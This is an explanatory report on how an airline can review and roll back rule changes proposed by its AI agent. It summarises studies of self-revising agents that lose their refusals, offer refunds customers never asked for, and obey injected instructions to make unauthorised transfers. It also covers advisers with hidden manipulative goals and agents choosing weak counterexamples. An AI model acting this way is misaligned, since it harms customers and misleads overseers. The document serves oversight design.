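The airline first has to decide what counts as a worse outcome. Under the new rule, 1,960 passengers a month who have clearly asked to cancel must answer an extra question. If the question alone counted as harm, the serious cases would be hard to find among the trivial ones. The airline could count only cases in which a passenger loses money or ends up with a booking they don't want, and give just a total for the extra questions.

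The simplest way to search for counterexamples is to replay past cases. Software picks old cancellations at random, runs the agent on them under both versions of the rules, and compares the outcomes. The passengers in the log never saw the new question, so a simulated passenger has to answer it. The simulated delays should match how long real passengers take to answer the agent's other questions, because a simulated passenger who always replied within two seconds would never miss a deadline or close the chat.

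Random replays mostly turn up common situations. To find rarer ones, the airline can vary the conditions at the rule's boundary, for instance with:

- a passenger who asks to cancel eight minutes before the full refund expires
- a parent who cancels one of four tickets
- a passenger who wants a different flight, where the booking system cancels the old ticket before it issues the new one

In the last case, the agent might stop halfway through a rebooking to ask whether it should cancel.

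Boundary cases are chosen for being difficult, so the share of them that go wrong is not the share of passengers who would suffer. Suppose 12 of 20 invented conversations set in the last ten minutes before a deadline end worse under the rule, and the booking log shows 80 real cancellations a month in those ten minutes. At the same rate, the rule would harm about 48 passengers a month.

The airline can also ask a second model to find a conversation that ends worse under the proposed rule than under the current ones. This model should receive the current rules, the proposed rule and a copy of the agent to experiment on. It should run each conversation on the copy, because a plausible story about what might go wrong could be false.

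There is a little evidence that running cases improves criticism. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that looks for flaws in behavioural experiments by simulating the participants. Four of its authors, who were therefore judging their own tool, rated its critiques alongside those of people and of a model that ran no simulations. The tool's critiques scored highest on the 14 questions that all three had criticised. Across all the critiques, though, the average score was only slightly higher with simulation (2.44 out of 3) than without it (2.31).

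### What the number of counterexamples means

Suppose the airline replays 150 random cancellations and three end worse. In each one, the passenger asked to cancel shortly before the deadline for a full refund and answered the agent's question after the deadline had passed. That is 2%, or 40 a month. The usual formula for a 95% interval works badly for rare events, and here it would give an impossible range of −0.2% to 4.2%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

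(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is the share of cases that ended worse, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. It runs from 0.7% to 5.7%, or 14 to 114 of the 2,000 cancellations a month.

The rule would also prevent about 40 unwanted cancellations a month, so the reviewer has to weigh the two harms. If a lost booking costs a passenger $300 on average and a missed deadline costs $120, the rule prevents losses of $12,000 a month and causes losses of about $4,800, but at the top of the interval it causes losses of nearly $13,700. A larger search could show which harm is greater. If 12 of 600 cases ended worse, the interval would narrow to between 23 and 69 missed deadlines a month, and the rule would prevent more losses than it caused even at the upper end.

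A counterexample can also suggest a better rule. The agent could mention the deadline when it asks for confirmation, which would help passengers who are still reading the chat but not those who have left. The revised rule would then need its own search for counterexamples, using new cases.

Finding no counterexamples doesn't prove that there are none. If a rule harms a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. So 3/n is a rough upper limit on the rate of harm. Finding no harm in 150 cases is still compatible with a rate of 2%, or 40 passengers a month, as many as the rule would protect. To bring the limit down to four a month, the airline would have to replay 1,500 cases without finding any harm.

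These calculations work only for randomly chosen cases, so the proposal should state how many cases the search covered, who or what chose them, and what counted as worse. For example, it might read, "Software picked 150 of October's cancellations at random. Three ended worse for the passenger, all because a refund deadline passed." The reviewer can turn this into a monthly estimate, which they couldn't do with "I tested the rule widely and found only minor issues".

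### Whether it helps to read both sides

A proposal can also include an argument against the change, such as that most passengers know what they want and shouldn't have to say it twice. It is less clear whether such arguments improve the reviewer's decision. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies whose participants were in a similar position to the airline's reviewer. They had help from a model they knew was usually, but not always, right, and had to decide whether to accept its answers.

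In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own answer was right for three of the four. Participants made a guess, questioned the model in a chat, and then answered again. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one defending each answer.

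Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. They would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who had read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. The arguments did make people move less towards the model's answer. People who had read them were also more accurate when the model was wrong. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong.

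The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant got the answer right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Catching contradictions may stop working with better models, whose mistakes could be consistent with everything else they write.

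The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read a model's answer with its reasoning and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of questions to look into, written by the same model. The list didn't help, since accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

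After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and so were the later participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time. The group was too small to show that people do equally well without AI, but its two best members beat all 106 participants in the main study.

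The airline's reviewer could easily make the same mistake. They might look up the cancellation policy, find an instruction to respect customers' wishes, and become more confident in the rule without learning anything about deadlines. An argument against the rule may help them resist a bad proposal. But if the proposal only suggests that they "check the refund deadlines", they still have to do the search, so it should include the finding that three of 150 passengers missed theirs.

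### Debate and written critiques

Showing a judge both sides is an older idea in research on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending it.

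*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. By 2024, experiments with AI judges found that debate did not consistently beat answering directly if the debaters had no such extra information.

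CriticGPT, a 2024 model that wrote critiques of other models' work, did better at this than individual people. But according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people working with it did no better than the model alone.

More recent studies have tested debate on larger groups. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser that argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

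This is evidence for debate, but the gain is smaller than it looks because the debate group started below 50% and would have improved even if the debate had only made people guess at random. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also low for a reviewer whose approval changes 2,000 cancellations a month. Groups did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers combined members' separate votes and gave more weight to confident members. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing. For an important proposal, the airline could ask three people to decide separately and then count their votes.

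A single critic can also talk people out of a correct view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 better after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser. When the adviser argued against people's initial beliefs, accuracy among those with mainstream scientific views fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A proposal that contained only an attack on the rule could likewise lead the reviewer to reject a good change, so the agent should be able to reply to the critic.

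The way debaters argue affects the verdict too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as extra length, jargon or faulty logic. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The study used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

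People were also right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this large gap, because the study used only four stories and fixed the order within each one. The two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier.

Among the participants who explained their decision, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only an association, but it fits the results of a study in which Jain and colleagues compared arguments with evidence. Their participants checked facts in sentences written by AI, including 280 on which an AI fact-checker was unsure. On those 280, people working unaided were right about 69% of the time. Seeing two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them. Seeing search results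 and quoted passages, without any AI verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%. This benefit disappeared in a later round, when participants had more practice.

Critiques that point to evidence also helped in a more realistic task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed requests for a default judgment, which a creditor can win in court when the debtor doesn't respond. The students checked the requests against a list of legal requirements, and half of them saw an AI model's opinion on each requirement, with quotations from the case files. The students who saw the model's opinions were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. They caught most of the model's mistakes but accepted a few they might have spotted on their own.

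Help improved the students' ability to catch faults most clearly when the creditor asked for more than the original complaint allowed. Students with help rejected 17 of these 18 faulty requests, while those without it rejected 11. But the files contained the answer to each question, and the students could check a quotation in seconds. A reviewer who wants to know how passengers will behave next month has no such file. The nearest equivalent is a replayed conversation, so each counterexample should link to one that the reviewer can read.

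### What a second model can catch

If the airline uses a second model as a critic, it needs to know how often the critic misses a fault. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this on changes to Django, a tool for building websites. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 changes written by AI agents, at three levels of effort. By the researchers' standard, 55 of the changes were wrong, although all 55 had passed the usual tests.

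Approving such changes without waiting would be risky, because every combination of reviewing model and effort level accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. The strongest model, Opus, accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort. The reviewers also rejected 6% to 20% of the correct changes. However, the standard for counting a change as wrong may have been too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, a model read the original request and judged that it didn't require what the failing test checked for.

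The reviewers wrongly accepted a change 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect that made it wrong. The airline should therefore ask its critic for counterexamples as well as a verdict. If the critic writes "passengers near the refund deadline may lose money, but overall the rule is sound," the human reviewer can see the problem and decide how much it matters.

Long lists of criticisms can create extra work and distract reviewers from serious problems. When the AI conference AAAI-26 tried out AI reviews of research papers, people valued them for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), they also complained about length and nitpicking, which made more work for authors and other reviewers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) says that a detailed AI critique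 can influence which issues get attention. If the airline's critic lists 30 quibbles about wording, the reviewer may spend their time on those and overlook the deadline. The proposal could show the five most harmful counterexamples and link to the rest.

If the reviewer discusses the proposal with the agent, a second model can also monitor the conversation for signs of manipulation. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as whom to hire or whether to give a coding agent access to their files. The adviser had a hidden goal in two of them. Half of the participants also had a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and privately warned them if it detected manipulation. Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it.

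The warnings also made honest advisers succeed 8.6 percentage points less often. If a manipulated decision does as much harm as rejecting a good proposal, the warden is worthwhile only when at least one proposal in five is manipulative. If it does ten times as much harm, one in 40 is enough. The warnings may do less harm than this suggests, since people who refused an honest request for file access usually offered something narrower, such as a single file. The airline probably doesn't need a warden for a confirmation rule, but might want one for a proposal that could come from an attacker.

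### When the agent chooses its own counterexamples

An agent could meet a demand for counterexamples by writing "some passengers may find the question repetitive", which is true but doesn't weaken the proposal. Even an honest agent could do this, because if it overlooked refund deadlines when it wrote the rule, it will probably overlook them again when it looks for faults.

Telling the agent to include contrary evidence may not be enough. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of research agents whose leader revises the team's knowledge and skills after each project. The leader's instructions are to keep contradictory evidence, uncertainty and the conditions under which a finding holds. Before a revision takes effect, software checks its references, structure and required resources, but nobody has to show that it improves later work. Such checks can catch a missing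 reference but can't distinguish a serious counterexample from a trivial one.

The evidence that agents choose weak counterexamples is indirect. The coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested raised hardly any of the concerns that human reviewers had about changes to instructions, so agents seem poor at criticising rules. But those agents were reviewing other people's changes, and an agent that knows its own tools well might do better. The airline can get counterexamples from other sources, so it doesn't have to settle this question.

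One source of counterexamples is an independent critic, preferably a different model, which should not see the agent's arguments for the rule. Results from Shen and colleagues suggest that a second model can catch wrong changes that the first misses. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku, the smallest model, rejected 27 at high effort. Both rejected 22 of the same changes, so together they rejected 34. Asking the same model again may add less. Opus repeated 20 reviews at high effort and never changed its verdict, though with so few repeats the true rate of change could still be about 15%. Two critics will raise more false alarms than one, and models from the same company may miss the same errors.

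Random sampling lets software pick the cases instead of the agent, but it can miss rare harms. A problem that affects 10 of the 2,000 monthly cancellations has a 47% chance of not appearing in 150 random cases, even if it is serious every time.

Stored failures can fill part of this gap. The airline can keep every conversation that led to a serious complaint, along with every counterexample from earlier proposals, and test each new rule on all of them. If a passenger once lost a refund because the agent asked too many questions, the airline would test the confirmation rule on that case from the start. As with held-out tasks, the agent shouldn't be able to read the collection. Even a large collection contains only the kinds of harm that somebody has already noticed.

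| Source of cases | Harm it finds best | What the airline can conclude from the count |
|---|---|---|
| Random past cases | Common problems | An estimate of how many passengers the rule would harm |
| Variations at the rule's boundary | Problems with deadlines, exceptions and unclear words | A monthly figure only after checking how often such cases occur |
| An independent critic | Problems that the agent overlooked | That a problem exists, but not how common it is |
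| Stored failures | Old problems that return | Whether the rule repeats a known mistake |
| The agent's own list | Problems that depend on details of its tools | Very little if the list is short |

The proposal should label each counterexample with its source. The agent's own list can stay, since it takes little time to read and may contain something that nobody else would think of. After 20 or 30 proposals, the airline can check how many of the serious counterexamples from other sources the agent had also listed. If it had listed almost none, the reviewer should stop treating a short list from the agent as a good sign.

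## Predicting side effects and planning how to undo the change

A *side effect* is a change in the agent's behaviour outside the cases the proposal is meant to change. The airline's rule is meant for cancellations, but it might also make the agent ask for confirmation before moving a passenger to another seat. Some side effects are welcome, such as the agent taking more care with refunds. A search for counterexamples concentrates on cancellations, so it can easily miss changes in the agent's other work.

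### What happens when agents revise themselves without review

Much of the evidence on side effects comes from agents that revised themselves without a person checking the changes. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) lists reports of agents becoming less safe after changes to their models, memory, tools and workflows, nearly all from work with text and code.

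Revisions unrelated to safety can still make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, and save notes on how to do them. With these notes, all seven models tested carried out harmful requests more often. On one test of web agents, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%. Replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length left the rates close to where they had started, so the content of the notes was probably responsible. The notes mostly explained how to complete tasks rather than when to refuse them.

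In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss in a single coding agent. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of drawing lessons from ordinary programming tasks. They also describe a service agent that notices refunds earn good ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. The airline's agent could learn to do the same from its passengers' ratings.

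Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, traced how such a loss can happen. They let a simulated banking agent improve a written skill by practising on harmless tasks. Its success rate on 135 test cases rose from 74.1% to 83.7%, with 23 cases fixed and 10 broken. They then hid an attacker's instructions in data the agent could look up. The old agent made unauthorised changes to the account, such as transfers, in 58.3% of runs, compared with 68.5% for the improved one.

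The new skill told the agent to look at recent transactions and related files before acting. This was sensible, but the attacker had put instructions in those places. The improved agent was slightly less likely to obey them after reading them, but it read them in 94.3% of runs, up from 82.0%.

A second method in the same study raised the success rate even more, to 85.9%, while the rate of unauthorised changes stayed almost the same, at 59.5%. So an agent can improve without becoming much less safe. Some of the ten broken cases may also have been due to chance, because the unchanged agent's results differed between reruns in 10 of 135 comparisons.

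*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that had revised themselves with unrevised copies. It used an automatic search to find tasks that the copy handled safely and the revised assistant didn't. In the 720 tests chosen this way, the revised assistants behaved unsafely in 316, for example by disclosing private information, and the copies in none. Over all 3,435 tests that the search tried, the revised assistants failed 1,105 (32%) and the copies 833 (24%). Because the search was looking for failures, neither the 316 of 720 nor the 32% estimates how often revised agents fail in ordinary use.

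Das and colleagues' examples are useful to a reviewer whatever the true rate is. New rules with words like "always" or "all future" often took priority over the assistant's original safety instructions. The word "any" in the airline's rule could have a similar effect. In another of their examples, a revised tool hid private details only when the assistant specifically asked it to.

Agents can also get worse at their ordinary work. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 runs in which a model revised a coding agent's instructions and tools. Among tasks whose content the model had never seen, the edits fixed 148 and broke 134.

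However, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that agents that modified themselves while taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not become less safe. That test covered only a few open models, and the same report found that safety declined in other settings.

These experiments suggest that even if a proposal is only about cancellations, the airline should also test whether the agent still refuses what it should refuse, keeps other passengers' details private and ignores instructions hidden in messages. None of the experiments shows whether a human reviewer would have caught the bad revisions.

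### How to predict side effects

The airline could prepare its forecast in five steps:

1. Software lists every skill and tool that involves a cancellation, and somebody at the airline adds whatever lies outside the agent, such as the call centre and the refund deadlines.
2. The airline picks past cases from three groups: tasks on that list, a random sample of all other tasks, and a fixed set of safety cases.
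3. Software runs the old version twice and the new version once on every case.
4. It repeats the cases that came out differently, and a person reads those that changed again.
5. The agent writes its predictions, each with a number, a date and a way to check it.

The second run of the old version shows how much changes by chance. Suppose the airline replays 300 conversations unrelated to cancelling. The two runs of the old version differ in 24 of them, and the new version differs from the first old run in 45. The rule has therefore probably changed about 21 outcomes, or 7%, in tasks it was never meant to affect. Without the second run, the reviewer might have attributed all 45 differences to the rule. Chance often accounts for a large part of the total. Half of the changed outcomes that Wang, Ge and colleagues reran did not happen again.

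The agent shouldn't pick the test cases, because it may test only what it is trying to fix. In VERSE, the model could try a draft edit before submitting it. When its own working procedures stayed fixed, only 2 of its 89 trials included a task that the coding agent could already do, so the other 87 could not have revealed that the draft broke something. Models that could revise their procedures learned to include such tasks more often, in 34 of 81 trials.

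A prediction such as "few passengers will mind" is hard to prove wrong. The following ones are not.

| Prediction | Probability | Due | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for confirmation in no more than 2 seat changes | 90% | End of the trial | Search the chats for the question |
| Fewer than 5% of passengers leave the chat before answering | 80% | After a month of full use | Count the unanswered questions |
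| No more than 60 passengers miss a refund deadline while the question is waiting | 75% | After a month of full use | Compare the time of the request with the time of the cancellation |
| The call centre gets no more than 60 extra calls about cancellations | 70% | After a month of full use | Compare call records with the month before |

### Scoring the predictions over many proposals

When the predictions fall due, somebody should record which came true. This has to be a person or a program other than the agent. The Brier score is a standard way to score predictions that come with probabilities:

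(1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability of prediction i, oᵢ is 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't, and *n* is the number of predictions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always writes 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the agent makes 80 predictions over 20 proposals, gives each a probability of 90%, and 56 come true. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score the reviewer would have got by assuming 50% each time. If the agent had written 70% each time, its score would have improved to 0.21.

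An agent can get a good score by predicting only what is almost certain, such as "fewer than 1,000 extra calls". The airline should therefore set the questions and let the agent fill in the numbers. Predictions about rejected proposals can't be checked, so the score covers only proposals that the reviewer found convincing.

The airline can also score the agent's list of tasks that a change might damage. *Precision* is the share of listed tasks that got worse, and *recall* is the share of worsened tasks that were on the list. Suppose the airline checks 20 kinds of task after each of the 20 proposals, making 400 checks in all. The agent listed 60 as at risk, and 40 got worse, including 12 that it had listed. Its precision is 12/60 = 20% and its recall is 12/40 = 30%. An agent that listed 60 at random would average 10% precision and 15% recall.

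*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model revises a coding agent. With each edit, the model must list the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it may break. The next round of tests checks both lists, and the software automatically reverts edits that didn't work.

| Predictions over nine rounds, 89 tasks | Precision | Recall | Random guessing (precision, recall) |
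|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5%, 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6%, 5.4% |

The model was about five times better than chance at predicting its successes but only about twice as good as chance at predicting damage, and it missed almost nine in ten of the tasks that got worse. In VERSE, only about one in ten of the predicted successes came true in the next run. These results come from coding agents, and an agent that knows its customers well might do better. For now, the replayed cases should count for much more than the agent's forecast. The airline can use the scores to decide whether that should change.

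### How much an undo restores

The reviewer can accept more uncertainty about side effects if the airline can take the rule back. Wang and Qi divide this into three measurable questions:

- Does the undo need a new approval? If the platform kept the old version, it can simply write it back. If not, somebody has to create a replacement, and the replacement needs the same check as any other change.
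- How much of the old behaviour returns? They measure this as the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change.
- How many outcomes changed while the new rule was live? This is the share of test tasks that came out differently under the new rule than under the old one. They call it the *blast radius*.

They tested all three by changing the instructions of a simulated airline agent. Two runs of the unchanged agent gave the same outcome on 95% of 20 test tasks, so no undo could be expected to do better. After they restored a stored copy of the old instructions, agreement was again 95%, as expected with identical text. This result provides a baseline for the harder case.

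For that case, the researchers hid the old instructions and asked a model to write an undo, which produced three versions. With these applied, the agent's outcomes matched the original agent's on 75%, 83% and 90% of 30 tasks, while two runs of the original agree on 98%. On average, the regenerated undos fell 16 percentage points short of that baseline, with a 95% interval of 7 to 27. The three were close rewrites of one another, so this tests only one kind of undo. The platform's check also rejected all three, so none would have gone live.

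To measure how many task outcomes a change affects, Wang and Qi ran three approved changes, one at a time, on 50 tasks. The changes altered 24%, 28% and 24% of outcomes, compared with 8% between runs of the unchanged agent. After subtracting this noise, they estimated that a change affected 17% of tasks on average, with an interval of 8% to 27%. Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 went the other way, so the average success rate barely moved.

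The blast radius includes both improvements and damage. A rule that repaired 17% of tasks and broke none would have the same blast radius as one that broke 17% and repaired none, so the proposal should report repaired and broken tasks separately.

Keeping the old text may not be enough if the change affects more than text. Suppose a change sets a time limit to 60 seconds. To undo it, the software needs a record that the limit was 30 before, or that there was no limit. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write 600 changes to agents' settings, tools and other parts, each with its own undo. They tried every undo from different starting states. In 197 cases, the change improved the agent but the undo failed the test.

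This figure probably overstates how hard undoing is. The model had to write each undo with a limited set of commands. With a larger set, a program with access to the right information could reverse 191 of the 197. But the figure is still a good reason to test an undo from more than one starting point, because an undo that works on the day of the proposal may fail a month later, when other settings have changed.

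### When a change could go live without a person

Based on these measures, Wang and Qi let a change go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has a verifier whose measured strength is above a set minimum. If the verifier hasn't been measured, the platform blocks automatic release and records the reason. On their platform, edits to instructions, tools and skills can qualify, but changes to model weights need human approval because the available verifier isn't reliable enough.

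The rule rests on three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A platform has to measure its verifier's strength | Good: their own judge had failed without any error message |
| A weaker verifier approves worse changes | Unconfirmed: the trend could have been chance |
| A stored copy restores the old behaviour and a regenerated undo doesn't | Good for instructions, untested for tools, skills and weights |

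Wang and Qi also can't say in general how strong the verifier must be. In their data, choices got worse when the verifier's strength was below a threshold that ranged from 0.41 to 0.56, depending on how many runs the verifier averaged.

The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't limit how much harm a change can do. Suppose the airline's agent proposed to pay refunds of up to $200 without a supervisor's approval. The proposal would meet both conditions if the airline kept the old text and had an excellent verifier, but restoring the old text wouldn't bring the money back. Wang and Qi acknowledge that a platform has to track effects such as refunds separately. They also designed the rule for ordinary mistakes, not for an agent under an attacker's control.

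The airline could add a third condition, that any harm the change could do before someone stopped it is small and the airline can compensate for it. The confirmation rule might meet this condition, since the airline can repay a passenger who misses a refund deadline. The rule would still need human review, because informed people may disagree about the extra questions.

### What restoring the old text leaves behind

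*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's knowledge, which software can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which software can reverse only in part. *L3M* (2026) makes the same distinction for an agent that records code changes in its local copy of a project. The system can restore the agent's own state, but it cannot take back what others have already seen. The paper lists sending code to a remote server among the actions that nobody can undo.

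*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for an exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever performs the undo must already have the authority to do it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Restoring a cancelled flight booking usually fails the third requirement, because the airline may already have sold the seat to someone else.

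Restoring an old copy can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then somebody else edited it. Restoring the saved file removed both edits in all eight cases. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit if the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged if they were on the same line.

The airline could easily run into this. Suppose the confirmation rule goes into version 15 of the cancellation instructions, and two days later a colleague adds a line about unaccompanied children, which makes version 16. Restoring version 14 would also delete the colleague's line. The airline should remove only the confirmation rule, but the result is a text that the agent has never used. Wang and Qi's finding about stored copies doesn't cover it, so the airline should rerun its test cases.

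Changes to the agent's memory are harder to notice. During the trial, the agent might write itself a note that passengers like to be asked before anything happens. The rollback removes the instruction to ask but leaves the note, so the agent may keep asking. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that a rollback also cover summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions, stored plans and external outputs that came from the change. Software can find these only if it has tracked them, for example by labelling every note with the version of the rules in force when the agent wrote it.

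| What happened under the new rule | Does restoring the text reverse it? | What the airline can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked before cancelling | Yes, for future passengers | Nothing more |
| The agent wrote notes about confirming | No | Delete or review notes with that version's label |
| The agent adapted its refund skill to the rule | No | Reverse both edits together |
| A passenger missed a refund deadline | No | Pay the difference |
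| A passenger left the chat and believed the booking was cancelled | No | Contact the passenger before the flight |
| The agent sent a message describing the new procedure | No | Send a correction |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure and, before the change goes live, identifying any effects that can't be reversed. The airline could rehearse the rollback by adding the rule to a copy of the agent, running 50 simulated conversations so that the agent writes notes, removing the rule and repeating the old tests. If the results differ from the original agent's by more than two runs of the original differ from each other, some effect of the rule remains.

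### Trials, expiry dates and rollback triggers

Since the airline can't take back everything that happens under a new rule, it should limit how much happens before somebody looks at the results. With 2,000 cancellations a month, a seven-day trial on 10% of traffic exposes about 47 of them:

2,000 ÷ 30 × 7 × 0.1 ≈ 47.

If 2% of passengers miss a refund deadline because of the rule, the trial harms about one person, while a month of full use harms 40. Software should assign passengers to the trial at random. The 90% of passengers outside the trial then provide a comparison from the same week, so the reviewer won't mistake the effects of a strike or a storm for an effect of the rule.

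A trial this small limits the damage better than it measures it. The next table gives the chances for different rates of harm.

| Share of passengers harmed | Expected number among 47 | Chance of seeing none | Chance of seeing three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 | 39% | 7% |
| 5% | 2.4 | 9% | 42% |
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.7% | 86% |

The trial can't show that the rule works either. If 2% of cancellations are unwanted under the present rules, the airline would expect only about one among 47 even without the new rule. Evidence of the benefit has to come from held-out tasks. The trial is meant to catch common problems that simulated passengers don't have, such as leaving the chat to catch a train.

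Overlapping changes make live results much harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026. One was the instruction to keep responses short, another lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the third had a bug that made the agent keep forgetting its earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in its own use or tests. It has since promised longer test periods and gradual releases for changes that could reduce quality. The airline should run one trial at a time on cancellations, or randomly assign passengers separately for each trial.

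A *rollback trigger* is a result, stated in advance, that ends the trial. After a problem appears, people can always find a reason to wait a few more days, so the proposal should settle the matter before anyone has seen the results. For example:

- If three passengers miss a refund deadline because of the question, software restores the old rule the same day.
- If the agent stops halfway through a rebooking and leaves a passenger without a ticket, one case is enough.
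- The head of customer service can end the trial at any time without giving a reason.

The first trigger follows from the table. If the true rate is the 2% the reviewer accepted, the trigger has a 7% chance of stopping the trial unnecessarily. If the true rate is 10%, it has an 86% chance of stopping the trial. At 5%, it would miss the problem more often than not, which is a reason to run the trial for longer. The agent shouldn't be able to change the trigger or delay the rollback.

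An *expiry date* ends the rule automatically unless somebody renews it. Without one, a rule stays until someone decides to remove it, and most people have more urgent work. The airline could let the confirmation rule expire after three months of full use. By then, the reviewer would be able to compare the agent's predictions for the first month with what happened.

If the agent proposes several rules a week and each has an expiry date, the renewals will soon add up to another long queue, and a tired reviewer may renew everything. A rule that lapses can also break others that depend on it, so the airline should check an expiry for side effects as it would any other change. Expiry dates make most sense for rules with a temporary cause or an uncertain benefit, and a rule against disclosing passport numbers shouldn't have one.

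### Whether reversibility makes reviewers careless

A reviewer who reads "this change is fully reversible" may feel free to think less carefully about it. Some relaxation is reasonable, since a mistake that lasts a week does less harm than one that lasts a year. But the claim can be wrong, and even a reversible change may stay in place for a long time.

Waghmare and Sufi's work gives some reason to distrust the label. Sufi used an AI model's suggestions to rate how easily people could undo the effects of 148 tools. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels in their registry, and 67 put the tool in a class that was harder to undo. Sufi approved most of the suggestions in batches, so neither the ratings nor the labels are a reliable standard, but the disagreements were mostly in one direction. The researchers conclude that having an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone.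 They did not test whether the labels made anyone less careful.

Anthropic could reverse all three of its changes. It withdrew the instruction about length after four days, fixed the bug after 15 and restored the old reasoning default after 34. At the airline, 34 days of full use would mean almost 2,300 cancellations.

A limited trial protects against this much better than just being able to undo the change. Suppose a reviewer normally approves 15% of bad rules, but approves all of them when they are described as reversible. Nearly seven times as many bad rules go live, but each affects only 47 cancellations in the trial instead of 2,000 in a month of full use, about 43 times fewer. The reviewer would then do less harm by approving every rule for a trial than by reviewing carefully and approving rules for a month of full use.

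A trial only works if bad rules end with it. A rule that harms 2% of passengers has a 39% chance of harming nobody in a trial of 47, and a reviewer could easily mistake that for proof that the rule is safe. Extending the rule to everyone therefore needs a more careful review than the trial did, with all the evidence from tests and counterexamples, and should not happen automatically because no harm appeared in the trial.

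More specific wording in the proposal may help too. The airline's card could replace "reversible: yes" with: "We can restore version 14 within a minute, without a new approval. We cannot restore refunds that passengers have already lost. We expect about one lost refund during the trial and 40 a month after that."

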